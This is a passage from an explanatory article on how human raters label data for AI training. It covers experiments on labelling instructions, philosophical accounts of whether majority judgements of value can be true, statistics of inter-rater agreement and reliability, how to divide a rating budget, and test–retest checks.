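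Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. One was that the raters who judged features lacked context, since an outfit might seem revealing for an office but not for a party. The researchers told a further group the purpose of the judgement, for example that they were considering clothes for an office or school. This group's labels still differed significantly from the direct verdicts. For comments, the added context raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%. Asking whether an item complied with the code rather than violated it made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

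The researchers suggest that raters gave the benefit of the doubt because wrongly finding a violation might harm another person, while wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes the dog. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary what was at stake, so it can't confirm the explanation.

The gap also appeared in trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, and a small language model, ALBERT, on each type of label, then tested them on direct verdicts about new items. In all four settings, the models trained on labels worked out from features were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the data.

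On the forum comments, switching ALBERT from feature-based labels to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature-based labels and replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT improved it by 2.1%. But results on the comments varied a good deal between training runs, and for some models the difference between label types was not significant in a paired test.

Testing models against direct verdicts favours models trained on direct verdicts. That is the right test if the aim is to reproduce how people apply a code, but it can't show that the more lenient verdicts are more correct. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should establish the facts first and then apply the rule, or reach a verdict and then justify it. If a model will decide whether posts break a policy, the practical advice is to show raters the policy and ask them for that decision. They can still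 mark the features as reasons.

### Writing the standard down

The effect of a written rule depends on how much of it the raters receive. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to answer "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" A control group answered that second question with only a short definition of hate speech.

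| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. By either measure, the detailed guidelines made a large difference, while the short definition made none. The posts that divided the control group also did not differ systematically from those that divided the personal-view group, which suggests that people given a brief definition fell back on their own views. A developer who asks raters to follow "our policy" but gives them only two sentences of it may therefore be collecting their personal opinions. The experiment was small and covered one subject, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

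Dataset creators can ask raters for their own view (survey-style labelling) or ask them to apply a written standard (rule-based labelling). Röttger and colleagues argue that creators should choose one and say which, because disagreement means different things in each. Under a written standard, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and either can be fixed. In a survey, disagreement may be a real difference of belief, which the survey is meant to capture, or it may be a mistake, and it is often impossible to tell which from the labels alone. Datasets that leave the choice to each rater neither survey opinion properly nor apply a single standard.

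Both methods take a lot of work to do well. A representative survey may need dozens or hundreds of raters per item. Röttger and colleagues cite one project that collected labels from 641 people but for only 15 examples. Rules require long documents and training for raters. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a leak in 2021. Rules still leave gaps, and even detailed legal definitions of hate speech are open to interpretation, so raters have to use their own judgement when the guidelines don't settle a case.

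The rise from 74% to 94% shows that people can apply a standard consistently, but not that the standard is right. Guidelines that counted every insult to a politician as hate speech might produce as much agreement as guidelines that counted none. When a rule is written down, though, people outside the project can read it, see which belief the developer chose and object to it. This is much harder when the standard exists only in the raters' heads.

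The two papers use the word "descriptive" in different senses. Röttger and colleagues use it for labelling that asks for the rater's own belief, including a belief about what is hateful, and contrast it with "prescriptive" labelling, in which raters follow written guidelines. Balagopalan and colleagues use it for labelling that asks which factual features an item has, and contrast it with the "normative" question of whether the item violates a rule.

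Balagopalan and colleagues would classify both of Röttger and colleagues' methods as descriptive, because raters in both judge whether a post is hateful, not whether it violates a policy. The distinction is subtle when the definition of hate speech comes from the policy itself. But Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest that raters can answer differently when asked whether a post fits a definition than when asked whether it violates a policy, so it is safer to use the wording that matches the decision the model will make.

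### When the majority would be right

Neither experiment shows whether the majority label is true. Philosophers have long disagreed about what truth would amount to here, and their answers have different consequences for a dataset. Colour is a useful starting point, because it seems to belong to objects and yet to have something to do with us. Macdonald (2015), in *What is Colour?*, gives the general form of what philosophers call a response-dependence account:

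$$X \text{ is } \phi \iff X \text{ is such as to induce response } R \text{ in persons } P \text{ in circumstances } C$$

For redness, $R$ is the experience of seeing red, $P$ is people with normal vision and $C$ is normal viewing conditions. Every labelling project also sets these variables, often without much thought, so that $P$ is whoever accepted the job and $C$ is whatever screen they were using. If the account is right about colour, and the raters have normal vision and good light, then a majority answer of "red" is very strong evidence that something is red, because looking red to such people is part of what it is to be red. The account is controversial even for colour. Macdonald rejects it, partly because colours look like features that surfaces have in themselves, regardless of who is looking.

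For taste, the classic attempt to fill in $P$ is *Of the Standard of Taste*, an essay by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume accepts that beauty is not a quality in objects but denies that all tastes are equally good. Nobody, he argues, takes seriously a person who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. His standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, perceive fine detail, have practised, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. Such people are rare, so on this view the majority label of an ordinary crowd has no special authority, and a developer should put effort into choosing the raters.

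Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

The majority was wrong in this story, and a physical fact proved it. An agreement score would also have counted the two experts as disagreeing with each other, although both were right. But the key confirms only the perceptual part of their judgement, that the wine tasted of leather and iron. It doesn't show whether the wine was otherwise good.

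The story also suggests a way to test raters. Hume remarks that "a good palate is not tried by strong flavours" but by mixtures of small ingredients. The hidden checks in Zhang and colleagues' dataset relied on obvious differences, so they could not catch people who missed fine ones. A developer who wants judges in Hume's sense needs checks with known answers that are hard to spot, such as a small error planted in a long reply.

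Even true judges will sometimes differ. Hume thinks a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that such differences of temperament are "blameless on both sides". No standard can settle them, so a majority among good judges would show only which temperament was more common among them. Hume is less tolerant about morals. When an ancient poet describes vicious conduct without disapproval, Hume considers this a real defect in the poem and refuses to share the poet's sentiments.

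Hume also points out that shared words can hide disagreement. Everyone praises elegance in writing and justice in conduct, because praise is part of what the words mean, but the agreement vanishes when people turn to particular cases. "Helpful" and "harmless" work the same way. Raters' agreement that replies should be helpful is very little evidence that they will choose the same reply.

### Ideal observers and the trouble with colour

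Ideal-observer theories apply a similar idea to morals. They hold that an act is wrong if an impartial, consistent observer who knew all the relevant facts would disapprove of it. A majority label is then an estimate of that observer's judgement. Giving raters more information and more time to think should improve the estimate, but adding raters who are all missing the same fact won't.

The difficulty is specifying the observer. An optician can identify normal vision without first deciding which things are red. Hume similarly claims that, in matters of taste, whether a critic is practised or prejudiced is a question of fact. It is much harder to list the qualifications of a good moral judge without making moral judgements. Someone has to decide, for example, whether strong loyalty to one's family is a bias or a sign of moral understanding.

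The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes the philosopher Crispin Wright's test for whether the judgements of a suitable subject determine the facts about a quality. Philosophers traditionally call shape a primary quality and colour a secondary one. According to the article's account of the test, moral values are neither primary nor secondary qualities.

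John McDowell, the best-known defender of the comparison between values and colours, thinks that both are real even though we can't understand either without reference to human responses. The main limitation of the comparison, which he stresses in *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), is that values have to merit a response, while colours only have to elicit one. If a tomato looks red to everyone with normal sight in good light, there is no further question of whether it deserves to look red, but if everyone approves of a punishment, we can still ask whether they should.

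The main objection to treating evaluative labels like colour labels is that the data record raters' responses, not whether the items merit them, and more responses of the same kind can't settle that question. Fitting-attitude theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* surveys, include this distinction in their definitions. On these theories, someone is admirable if it is fitting to admire them, whether or not anybody does.

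Millgram's *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint* makes a related objection in verse. Paint changes an object's colour by changing how it looks. If values worked like colours, a sufficiently advanced paintbrush could make evil deeds good by changing how people respond to them. Similarly, a chatbot reply that flatters the rater may win more votes without being any better, and a developer who defined quality as whatever wins votes would have no grounds for calling this an error.

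According to Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, McDowell's critic Simon Blackburn has a different worry, that people who think they simply see moral facts will dismiss their critics as blind. Ross and Turner reply that, in McDowell's view, people can learn to perceive more, as a listener can learn to hear jazz as more than noise. This seems a fair defence of McDowell, but a labelling project could still make the mistake that Blackburn describes. Researchers have good reason to exclude colour-blind raters from a study of colour, but if they exclude raters for failing to "see" that a joke is offensive, they assume the answer that the study was supposed to find.

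McDowell would look at the reasons for people's responses rather than count them. In *Projection and Truth in Ethics* (1988), he observes that if everyone came to prefer one flavour of ice cream, we would call it a coincidence of tastes, not the discovery of a truth. Moral agreement amounts to more than this only if some reasons for moral views are better than others, and giving people reasons differs from manipulating them. On this view, a unanimous label is weak evidence if there are no good reasons behind it, and a minority label with a strong argument may be correct. The written justifications that Wang and colleagues collected with their preference data would be worth reading to assess the reasons behind the labels.

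### Facts, attitudes and disagreement without error

Moral realists hold that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. The realist speaker in *An Ethical Dialogue* says it is a fact that we ought not to stamp on babies for fun. On this view, a majority label can't make a moral claim true, but it can be evidence for the claim if raters are more often right than wrong.

If five raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, and adding more raters will lower that figure. A researcher can measure how accurately raters judge image distortions. A moral realist believes that raters can also be accurate or inaccurate about moral questions, but has no agreed set of correct answers to check them against. Raters who grew up in the same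 society are also unlikely to make independent mistakes about these questions.

Other philosophers deny that moral statements are true at all. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, distinguishes two forms of this denial. One is J. L. Mackie's error theory, which holds that moral statements are attempts to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts. If so, the label "wrong" is never true, however many raters give it, although a model could still learn to predict the labels.

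The other form is expressivism, which holds that moral judgements express attitudes and don't describe facts. Ross and Turner explain Blackburn's version in terms of inputs, which are beliefs and perceptions about how things are, and outputs, which are attitudes for or against them. Two raters can understand the same reply identically and still give different outputs, which is what the question about different values is meant to detect. Blackburn applies expressivism to morals but not to colour because, as Macdonald notes, he thinks judgements of colour state facts.

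An expressivist treats a majority label as a summary of attitudes, but can still hold that some attitudes are better than others. McDowell explains that Blackburn allows us to call a moral judgement true if the outlook behind it stands up to criticism. Part of that criticism concerns consistency. If most raters condemn an insult to one religion and excuse the same insult to another, an expressivist can reject the majority's verdict without appealing to moral facts. So a developer who accepts expressivism still has a reason to look for such inconsistencies before training on the labels.

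The last possibility is faultless disagreement, in which two people disagree and neither has made a mistake. The obvious examples are about food. One way to explain them is that claims about taste contain a hidden reference to a standard. In Wright's (2021) example from *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value*, the claim that stewed boletus mushrooms in béchamel sauce are delicious would mean that they are delicious by particular standards. Each person can then be right by their own standard. But then they no longer seem to be disagreeing, any more than two people in different cities disagree when one says that it is raining and the other that it isn't. Relativists try to keep the disagreement by saying that both people are talking about the same claim, which is true for one and false for the other.

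McDowell warns against assuming that a disputed question has no answer merely because neither side is to blame for the disagreement. Both sides may be unable to reach the truth, or one person may have a sound argument that the other, through no fault of their own, can't appreciate. A split vote is therefore not enough to establish that a disagreement is faultless, which needs a separate argument.

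When neither side in a disagreement is mistaken, a majority label omits the standard by which it is true. If 70 of 100 raters prefer a chatty reply and 30 prefer a terse one, the majority label "the chatty reply is better" is true by the standard of the 70 but false by that of the 30. A developer can keep both facts by storing each answer with an identifier for the rater who gave it.

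## Measuring agreement between raters

If a dataset keeps every rater's answer, a developer can calculate inter-rater agreement using one of several statistics. Papers on perceptual judgements often report different statistics from papers on evaluative judgements, so comparing their figures directly can be misleading.

### Percentage agreement and the human ceiling

Percentage agreement is the chance that two raters, picked at random from those who judged an item, gave the same answer. If $n$ people judged the item and $n_j$ of them chose option $j$, it is

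$$A = \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

averaged over all items. Suppose five people compare two image patches and four choose the first. There are ten ways to pick two of the five people, and in six of them both chose the first patch, so agreement is 60%.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the human ceiling for LPIPS slightly differently, as $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of people who chose the first patch. This gives 68% for the same split. The result is 8 points higher because $p$ comes from only five answers, and the formula is equivalent to drawing one of them at random, putting it back and drawing again. One time in five, this compares a person's answer with itself.

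The researchers' description suggests that they put the observed shares into the formula. If so, their average ceiling of 73.9% corresponds to an agreement of $(5 \times 0.739 - 1)/4$, or about 67%, between different people. The ceiling would fall from 82.6% to 78% on the training distortions and from 69.5% to 62% on real systems. The versions of LPIPS with learned channel weights would then score slightly above the ceiling on both, not below it. As with the AligNet models, this would not mean that they perceive similarity better than people. With 100 answers per item, the two formulas give almost the same result, so the choice between them matters mainly for small panels.

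Percentage agreement alone does not distinguish perceptual judgements from evaluative ones, because it can be equally high for both. The published figure for image patches is 73.9%, the same as Röttger and colleagues obtained when they asked people whether they personally found posts hateful. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites earlier studies of preferences that found 73–77% agreement on text summaries, 63% on the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot replies, and 60% on music.

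### Correcting for chance

Raters who answer at random still agree some of the time, and they agree more often when one answer is much more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, calculates $P_e$ from how often each rater uses each label. Fleiss' kappa, for more raters, calculates it from how often each label is used across all raters.

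The order of the two distorted patches in the patch task is arbitrary, so answers should divide about evenly and chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 50\%$. The published agreement of 73.9% then gives a kappa of $0.239/0.5$, or 0.48, and the corrected 67% gives about 0.35.

For the hateful posts, the same 73.9% agreement gave a kappa of only 0.20. This implies chance agreement of about 67%, which happens when roughly 80% of all the answers are the same label ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). Raters would therefore have reached most of this agreement by using the common label 80% of the time without reading the posts.

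Correcting for chance lowers agreement on the summary preferences much less. If answers divide evenly between the two positions, 73–77% agreement is a kappa of 0.46 to 0.54, at least as high as for the patches. The 63% agreement on chatbot replies becomes a kappa of 0.26. The correction therefore removes one misleading similarity between the two kinds of judgement, but it does not clearly separate them.

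Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare, as harmful content usually is. Suppose two people check 100 posts. They both call 91 harmless, both call one harmful and disagree about the other eight. They agree 92% of the time, but each calls only 5% of posts harmful, so chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.16. The low kappa is warranted because they agreed on only one of the nine posts that either of them called harmful.

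Agreement also depends on which items researchers choose. Röttger and colleagues wanted disagreement, so they used only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one. They also put ten men and ten women in each group, expecting men and women to differ. Their agreement score of 0.20 is for personal views of difficult posts, and a random sample might give a higher score. The DreamSim researchers, by contrast, kept only triplets on which everyone agreed.

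Some similarity questions produce almost no agreement beyond chance. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) showed 115 people two pairs of words or pictures and asked which pair was more similar in meaning. Where exactly two people judged a comparison, they agreed 52.8% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.056. Where three did, Fleiss' kappa was 0.077. The kappas are low because people agreed little more often than they would by chance. The researchers attribute the low values to balanced answers, which they say raise chance agreement, but with two options, balanced answers reduce chance agreement to its minimum of 50%. They also report that 75.7% of comparisons had a majority answer, but this is weak evidence of consensus, since three people choosing between two options always produce a majority. The disagreement more likely arose because the researchers paired the words at random,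 so often neither pair had much in common.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against relying on percentage agreement. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when everyone judges every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when raters judge different items. But Fleiss' kappa also works when different people rate different items, as long as each item gets the same number of ratings.

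Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers and can give partial credit for near-agreement. It compares disagreement within items to disagreement across the whole dataset:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between two answers to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average difference between any two answers in the data. The researcher chooses how to measure a difference. For unordered labels, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. For numerical ratings, it is usually the squared gap between them. For ordered categories, one measure treats neighbouring categories as less different than distant ones.

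This choice can change the result substantially. Suppose two people rate two drawings from 1 to 5. They give the first drawing 1 and 2, and the second 4 and 5. With squared gaps, $D_o$ is 1 and $D_e$ is 6.67, so alpha is 0.85. If the researcher treats the ratings as unordered labels, the two people never agree and alpha is 0. A published alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it uses.

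### Ratings and the intraclass correlation

For ratings on a long scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Treat each rating as the sum of three parts: how highly people in general rate the item, how generous this rater is, and everything else, including lapses of attention and the rater's particular liking for this item. If the variances of these parts are $\sigma_I^2$, $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, the ICC for a single rater is

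$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Averaging the ratings of $k$ people leaves the first variance alone and divides the other two by $k$. If $\rho$ is the single-rater ICC, a little algebra gives the reliability of the average:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Psychologists have used the Spearman–Brown formula for over a century to work out how much longer a test must be to reach a given reliability. By a common convention, reliability below 0.5 is poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and from 0.75 to 0.9 good.

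Broukhim and colleagues used the ICC to estimate how many people are needed to rate chatbot replies reliably. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models, with two replies to each. One group of raters read the replies, and another heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Both groups saw the earlier conversation as text. Raters scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. They then chose the reply they preferred or called it a tie.

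The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and excluded 12 who preferred a nonsensical reply in an attention check. The remaining 94 rated up to 20 prompts each, which gave about nine ratings per reply in each format.

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Single-rater ICC | 0.241 | 0.312 |
| Average raters per reply | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| ICC of the average | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| Krippendorff's alpha on the ratings | 0.228 | 0.315 |

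For text, only about a quarter of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between replies. The Spearman–Brown formula reproduces the improvement from averaging:

$$\frac{8.9 \times 0.241}{1 + 7.9 \times 0.241} = 0.739 \qquad \frac{9.2 \times 0.312}{1 + 8.2 \times 0.312} = 0.807$$

The formula can also give the reliability of panels that the researchers did not recruit:

| Raters per reply | Text | Audio |
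|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Moderate reliability takes three raters for audio and four for text. Good reliability takes seven for audio and ten for text, so nine is a reasonable rule of thumb for both. The difference between the formats was not statistically significant. Both groups judged how good the replies were, so it also doesn't reflect a difference between perceptual and evaluative judgement.

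Longer replies got higher ratings in both text and audio, but the effect was about 40% larger for text. When raters named a winner, their ratings of the two replies differed by an average of 42 points for text and 28 points for audio. A developer who converts ratings into preferences with a cut-off chosen for text could therefore record real audio preferences as ties. In both formats, raters scored the second reply slightly higher, by about 2.6 points in audio.

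In the study, alpha calculated on the raw labels A, B and tie was 0.01 for audio and 0.03 for text. The researchers had varied the order of the replies, so two people who preferred the same reply could give opposite labels. A developer should convert A and B into the identity of the chosen item before measuring agreement.

### Comparing the two kinds within one study

Agreement figures from separate studies differ in their raters, items and scales as well as in the question, so it is better to compare two questions about the same items. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) had AI models turn unfinished shapes into drawings, then asked people to rate on five-point scales whether each drawing showed a recognisable object or scene and how creative it was. Recognisability is mostly a perceptual question, while creativity calls for an appraisal. Alpha was 0.40 for recognisability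 and 0.25 for creativity.

The gap is in the expected direction. However, the same paper reports that raters in an earlier project, who scored the creativity of human drawings using much the same method, reached an alpha of 0.40. Changing the raters and the drawings made as much difference as changing the question, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the gap.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to compare 90 pairs of chatbot replies, with three people rating each pair. Agreement (alpha) was 0.606 for similarity of form (how the replies are written), 0.329 for similarity of meaning and 0.373 for overall similarity. Form ratings followed visible features, such as whether both replies used lists, so they are close to perceptual judgements. Judging similarity of meaning requires interpretation but not a decision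 about which reply is better, so agreement can evidently fall a long way even without value judgements.

Part of this gap may also come from the choice of items, because Qiu and colleagues edited some replies to vary their form more while keeping the meaning. More variety between items raises $D_e$, and with it alpha, even if raters are no more precise. The share of ratings within one point of each other differed much less, at 84% for form and 82% for meaning.

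The table below compares these figures. Its last column gives the number of raters whose average would reach a reliability of 0.75 if each figure is treated as a single-rater ICC. This number is approximate for kappa and alpha, though the two statistics were close on the ratings of chatbot replies.

| Question | Kind | Agreement | Raters for 0.75 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this post hateful, under detailed guidelines? | Evaluative, with a rule | 0.78 (kappa) | 1 | Röttger and colleagues |
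| How similar is the form of these replies? | Perceptual | 0.61 (alpha) | 2 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Is this drawing recognisable? | Perceptual | 0.40 (alpha) | 5 | Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender |
| Which patch is closer to the original? | Perceptual | 0.35 (kappa, corrected) | 6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| How similar is the meaning of these replies? | Neither | 0.33 (alpha) | 7 | Qiu and colleagues |
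| How good is this spoken reply? | Evaluative | 0.31 (ICC) | 7 | Broukhim and colleagues |
| How creative is this drawing? | Evaluative | 0.25 (alpha) | 9 | Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender |
| How good is this written reply? | Evaluative | 0.24 (ICC) | 10 | Broukhim and colleagues |
| Do you personally find this post hateful? | Evaluative | 0.20 (kappa) | 12 | Röttger and colleagues |
| Which pair is more similar in meaning? | Neither | 0.08 (kappa) | 36 | Li and colleagues |

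Among the questions without a written rule, raters agreed more on the perceptual ones than on the evaluative ones. But the difference in agreement between patches and spoken replies is small, and a different choice of posts, drawings or replies could easily reverse it. A developer should therefore not use an agreement score to decide which kind of judgement a dataset contains.

High agreement between raters does not prove that their labels are a good training target. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to make their raters agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

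Low agreement can come from mistakes, real differences in belief, or both, and kappa, alpha and the ICC each combine these causes in a single number. Kraus and Kroll therefore recommend a small pilot in which the researcher reads the disagreements and checks whether clearer instructions would resolve them.

### How many raters to use

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters needed for a reliable average on each item. But developers usually have a fixed budget, so they have to choose between more raters per item and more items.

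Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a rating budget for benchmarks that compare two AI models. They built a simulator that imitates the rating patterns in five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. They made one simulated model worse than the other by a known amount, then tested thousands of ways to divide the budget to see which could reliably detect the difference.

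The usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. About 1,000 answers in total could be enough if the researchers divided them well between items and raters. Many items with a few raters each worked best when the researchers scored models on accuracy against the majority label, while fewer items with many more raters worked better when the score compared the whole distribution of answers.

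Other results on how many ratings to collect per item seem to conflict because the researchers were measuring different things. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 answers per item can make a comparison between models more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) ranked systems by their average scores and found that one rating on each of $n$ documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of $n/2$ documents.

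A short calculation shows why more items are better for an average score. Suppose the true difference between two systems varies across items with variance $\tau^2$, and each rater's answer adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With $N$ items and $K$ raters per item, the variance of the estimated average difference is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2}{NK}$$

If the budget $NK$ is fixed at 1,000, the second term is the same however the developer splits it between items and raters, and the first term shrinks as $N$ grows. With $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 3$, a thousand items with one rater each give a variance of 0.004, while a hundred items with ten raters each give 0.013. This reasoning fails when the score depends on how people disagree about each item, because disagreement can't be measured from a single answer.

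It also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same person rates many items. A strict rater is strict on every item, so adding items does not average out the strictness. When the simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset about chatbot safety. Judging a small panel that rates everything by its total number of answers therefore understates the risk.

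A few answers per item can be enough for training, as they were for LPIPS, but the test set needs more answers if the developer intends to report a human ceiling.

Giving easy items fewer raters can save some money. Broukhim and colleagues had AI models rate the same replies as people and found that people agreed more when the AI's ratings of the two replies were far apart. A single person picked the same winner as the full panel 76–78% of the time where this gap was widest, and 49–52% of the time where it was narrowest. The researchers suggest two raters for prompts with a wide gap and three for the rest. But the correlation between the gap and human agreement was modest (0.23 for audio and 0.38 for text), and this policy would assign too few raters to items where the gap is wide but people disagree.

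### Reliable averages and divided raters

A reliability of 0.80 for an average means that another panel of the same size, recruited in the same way, would produce similar averages, even if the people on each panel often disagree. In the drawing study, the average of 12 creativity ratings had an ICC of 0.80, although alpha between individuals was only 0.25. The two figures are consistent, since $12 \times 0.25/(1 + 11 \times 0.25)$ is exactly 0.80. By the same formula, the 20 people who gave their personal views of hateful posts would produce averages with a reliability of about 0.83, despite a kappa of 0.20.

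A large sample can reliably identify a slight majority even when individual raters often disagree. If 60% of a population prefers one of two replies, a sample of 1,000 people will almost certainly show that majority, but two people chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted an advertisement at one of four positions in a chatbot's reply and asked people to compare the versions across 258 conversations. To test reliability, they repeatedly split the conversations into random halves and estimated the preferred positions from each half. The two sets of estimates for overall preference matched closely, with a reliability of 0.966 when the advertisement was unlabelled and 0.975 when it was marked as sponsored.

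Individual answers were much harder to predict. The best model, which the researchers had trained on these preferences, correctly predicted 56% of new answers without the label and 51% with it. Guessing among the two versions and a tie would score 33%. Ai and colleagues point out that their reliability figure is not a human ceiling. They could not have calculated one from their dataset, which has only one answer per question for each comparison.

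Their estimates also show that a stable preference can be small. When the advertisement had no label, people liked it best late in the reply and next best at the end. The researchers estimate from their model that about 56% of people would choose the late position over the end, leaving aside ties and the order of presentation. That is useful to a company choosing one position for everyone, but it is little help in predicting what a particular user would prefer.

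Two reliable averages can disagree with each other. In the text and audio study, the readers' average and the listeners' average picked the same winner for only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance. Some pairs were close, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only clear winners. But a separate test confirmed that hearing the replies changed people's preferences on some prompts, in different directions. A developer who collected only one set of ratings would have seen respectable reliability and no sign of the disagreement.

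When raters want different things, a larger panel measures their average rating more precisely, but the average doesn't represent any individual rater's view better. If half the raters give a reply 20 out of 100 and the other half give it 80, a large panel's average will reliably be about 50, even though no rater gave that score.

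## Testing whether raters repeat their own answers

Two raters may disagree about an item because they hold firm but opposite views, or because both find the choice so close that they might answer differently tomorrow. To find out which, a researcher has to show each rater the same item again. Test–retest reliability is how closely a rater's later answers match their earlier ones.

Researchers rarely measure whether raters give the same answers when asked again, which is called test–retest reliability. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, report it. One person interviewed for the paper called the test "low-hanging fruit" for judging an annotator's quality.

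### Wavering raters and divided raters

Suppose two random raters agree on a comparison 74% of the time, roughly the published figure for image patches. Two very different groups of raters could produce that rate.

A developer who collects only one answer per rater cannot tell a wavering group from a divided one, however many raters they recruit. Suppose every rater in the wavering group chooses option A with probability 0.846 each time they answer. Two raters then agree $0.846^2 + 0.154^2 = 74\%$ of the time, and a rater's repeated answers match equally often. In the divided group, 84.6% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. Two raters still agree 74% of the time, but each rater's repeated answers always match.

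More generally, let each rater have their own probability of choosing A, with mean $\bar{p}$ and variance $v$ across raters. Agreement between raters ($B$) and agreement within raters ($W$) are then

$$B = \bar{p}^2 + (1-\bar{p})^2 \qquad W = B + 2v$$

The gap between them is twice the variance, so it grows as raters' tendencies move apart. Dividing it by the total disagreement between raters gives the share that comes from lasting differences:

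$$\text{lasting share} = \frac{W - B}{1 - B}$$

The share is 0 for the wavering group and 1 for the divided group. If raters gave the same answer again 87% of the time, the share would be $0.13/0.26$, or half.

Raters can disagree consistently for reasons other than their values. A colour-blind rater will repeat the same mistakes about colour. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a rater will also look perfectly reliable if they always take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive.

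### Running the test

The delay before repeating an item has to be long enough for raters to forget their earlier answers, because remembered answers make $W$ too high. But over a long delay, people may change their minds for good reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing at least 20 other items before repeating one, and preferably repeating it in a separate session. For datasets that many people will use, they suggest waiting one to two weeks.

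Raters should not see their earlier answers or know which items are repeats. When a comparison is repeated, the two options should also swap places. Someone who always clicks on the left will appear perfectly reliable if the order stays the same, but will choose the other option if it is reversed. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is useful for repeats too, because a rater who calls almost every post harmless will repeat most answers even without reading the posts.

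For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, chosen at random within each type of content, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Each rater must judge at least a couple of hundred items to meet both conditions, so a smaller job needs a larger share of repeats. In their example, five people make 10,000 ratings for $5,000, and repeating 5% adds 500 ratings and $250.

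Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate for one person. If the true rate is 74%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank ordinary raters. Pooling all 500 repeats reduces the margin to about 4 points for the whole workforce.

The test can also cause some of the inconsistency it measures. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that judging items again can make raters careless, easily distracted or less strict as they tire. This is a reason to use few repeats and space them out.

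### Repeating judgements of similarity and preference

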